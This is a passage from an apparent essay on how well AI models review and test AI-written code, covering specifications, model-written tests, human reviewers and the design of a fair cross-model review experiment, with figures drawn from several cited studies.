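In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that changing the reviewer does not solve a more basic problem. Any model that receives only the code has to infer from it what the code is for. If the code consistently does the wrong thing, the reviewer is likely to infer the wrong purpose and find that the code fulfils it, in effect checking the code against itself. Without the requirement, any reviewer could conclude that the account deletion function is meant to "delete accounts whose owners have not signed in for two years", which the function does correctly.

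The argument is too strong as a general rule, because models also know how software normally behaves. When Zietsman planted five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap year rule, Claude found them in every run without a specification. The argument holds better for rules specific to a field. Zietsman had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Amazon Q (using Claude Sonnet 4.5) review five functions that broke such rules, and each model reviewed each function five times.

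All 20 reviews missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. In another function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserve figures for jets and piston aircraft. Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. Using a different model therefore caught the fuel error but not the medical code error.

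Executable scenarios, which state what must happen in a given situation, caught all five bugs, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman knew the bugs when preparing the scenarios. An earlier experiment showed more convincingly, though by accident, that even a sentence can serve as a specification. The functions in that experiment contained short descriptions that stated the rules, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer was comparing the code with them.

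A specification helps only if it doesn't contain the producer's mistake. If the team writes "inactive means no sign-in for two years", every reviewer who checks the code against that definition will approve the faulty deletion function. Zietsman accepts this and leaves wrong specifications to be caught by user testing and other human work.

A model that sees the code before writing the specification can also copy a mistake from the code into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement and a C program that might be wrong. The models had to write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a verifier then tried to prove that the program met it.

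| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% |

*Based on 500 correct and 903 wrong programs, from Wang and colleagues; the last column follows from their counts.*

With GPT-5.5's specifications, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass was useful evidence of correctness. With GPT-5.4 mini's specifications, it was only 1.6 times as likely. A failure was weak evidence of an error with any of the models, because most correct programs failed too. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a model-written specification that Wang and colleagues could classify as faithful to the requirement.

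When a wrong program did pass, the specification had usually followed the program's mistake, as it had for 27 of the 33 wrong programs that passed with GPT-5.5. One of GPT-5.5's specifications for a correct program shows how this can happen. The program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1, and when GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that required the result to equal the same formula. A program will pass a specification that copies its formula even if the formula is wrong.

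A faulty specification can also reject correct code. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives the example of a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. The model's specification was valid in form, but no result could satisfy it if the list contained the same longest string twice.

### Running the code

Running a program shows what it does, which avoids mistakes made in reading the code. But someone still has to supply the expected answer to tell whether the result is right. If the test's author also misread "inactive", the faulty deletion function will pass the test.

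Model-written tests often trigger a fault without reporting it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and chose faults that most tests don't reveal. On average, sets of model-written tests made the fault affect the output for 32% to 39% of the programs, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but reported an error for only about 1% to 2%. When the models wrote the expected results from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and the highest detection rate was 28.6%.

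In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) varied the information given to the same five models when they wrote tests for their own faulty programs. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Once the code was in the prompt, adding the description made almost no difference.

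A fresh session didn't solve this problem because the model could still see the faulty code. With the code and the description in a new conversation, detection was 9 to 18 points lower than with the description alone, depending on the model. In the original conversation, it was 8 to 18 points lower. Hiding the code also helped when the description was vague, but even with the original descriptions, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults. A model that misread the task while coding may misread it again while testing.

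Such tests can protect a bug for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 pull requests from three Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour to pass, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Of the tests that required a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history studied. If a programmer later fixes the fault, such a test fails, which makes the fix look like a mistake.

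The set-up made this result more likely, because Haiku had to revise its tests until they passed on the faulty code. But many test generators similarly discard tests that fail, including those that fail because the code has a bug.

Zietsman cites an earlier study, from 2025, in which model-written tests concentrated on mistakes typical of models and neglected the more varied mistakes people make. Zietsman takes this to confirm that models share errors. But tests that concentrate on typical model mistakes should be good at catching them, so the finding could equally support using such tests on model-written code.

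The program that runs the tests can be faulty too. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, 12 of the defects were in the checks. One test never ran because the test program had no expected result for it. Running code also proves little if the reviewer runs the wrong program, as the Codex agent did when it tested only its own fix.

### A person

A person can know things that are in neither the code nor any model's training data, such as what a customer was promised. People can also question the requirement itself. A question such as "What do we mean by inactive?" could expose a misreading that the producer, the specification and the tests all share. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code were aimed at understanding the change, and AI reviewers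 made such comments less often.

People and models notice different things. Yang and colleagues found that when people and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written instruction file, people raised a concern the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. That figure doesn't show how often the AI raised something people had missed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had suggested, but that about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

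A human reviewer is still not fully independent. The students who wrote the missile interceptor programs made the same geometry mistakes without talking to each other. People who see a model's comments first also tend to concentrate on the lines it flagged, so their review is more independent if they do it before reading those comments.

### What would a fair test need?

A fair test would use natural defects, meaning errors that the producers made themselves. If two models, A and B, each review both their own and the other's faulty solutions to the same tasks, researchers can separate a shared blind spot from general ability:

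extra misses on own work = (A's miss rate on A's defects − B's miss rate on A's defects) − (A's miss rate on B's defects − B's miss rate on B's defects)

Suppose model A misses 50% of the defects in its own work and model B misses 40% of those same defects. If A misses 45% of the defects in B's work and B misses 35%, B is ahead by 10 points on both sets. The result is 0 because B is the better reviewer by the same margin on both. If A instead misses 35% of the defects in B's work and B misses 45%, the result is 20 points because each model does worse than the other on its own work.

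Xiang and colleagues crossed two producers and two reviewers in this way. If every faulty draft that a reviewer failed to repair counts as a miss, the result is about 15 points. But Claude had only 10 faulty drafts, so this could easily be chance.

The two reviewers should also be about equally strong, for example with similar detection rates on defects introduced by a third model. The mixed pair, with one review by A and one by B, should then be compared with two reviews by A and with two by B. To show that using different models helps, the mixed pair has to beat the better same-model pair, and not just by reporting more false alarms.

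The pairs being compared should cost the same. Song matched the number of reviews but couldn't compare their costs, and the price of a review varies greatly between models. If the mixed pair costs more, the extra money might instead buy a third review by the stronger model or a higher effort setting.

Finally, each model should review every artifact several times to show how much its runs differ. The researchers should treat the artifacts, not the runs, as the independent observations, and include enough artifacts to detect the effect size they expect. Confirming a gain of four points, like the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews, would probably take far more than Song's 30 artifacts.
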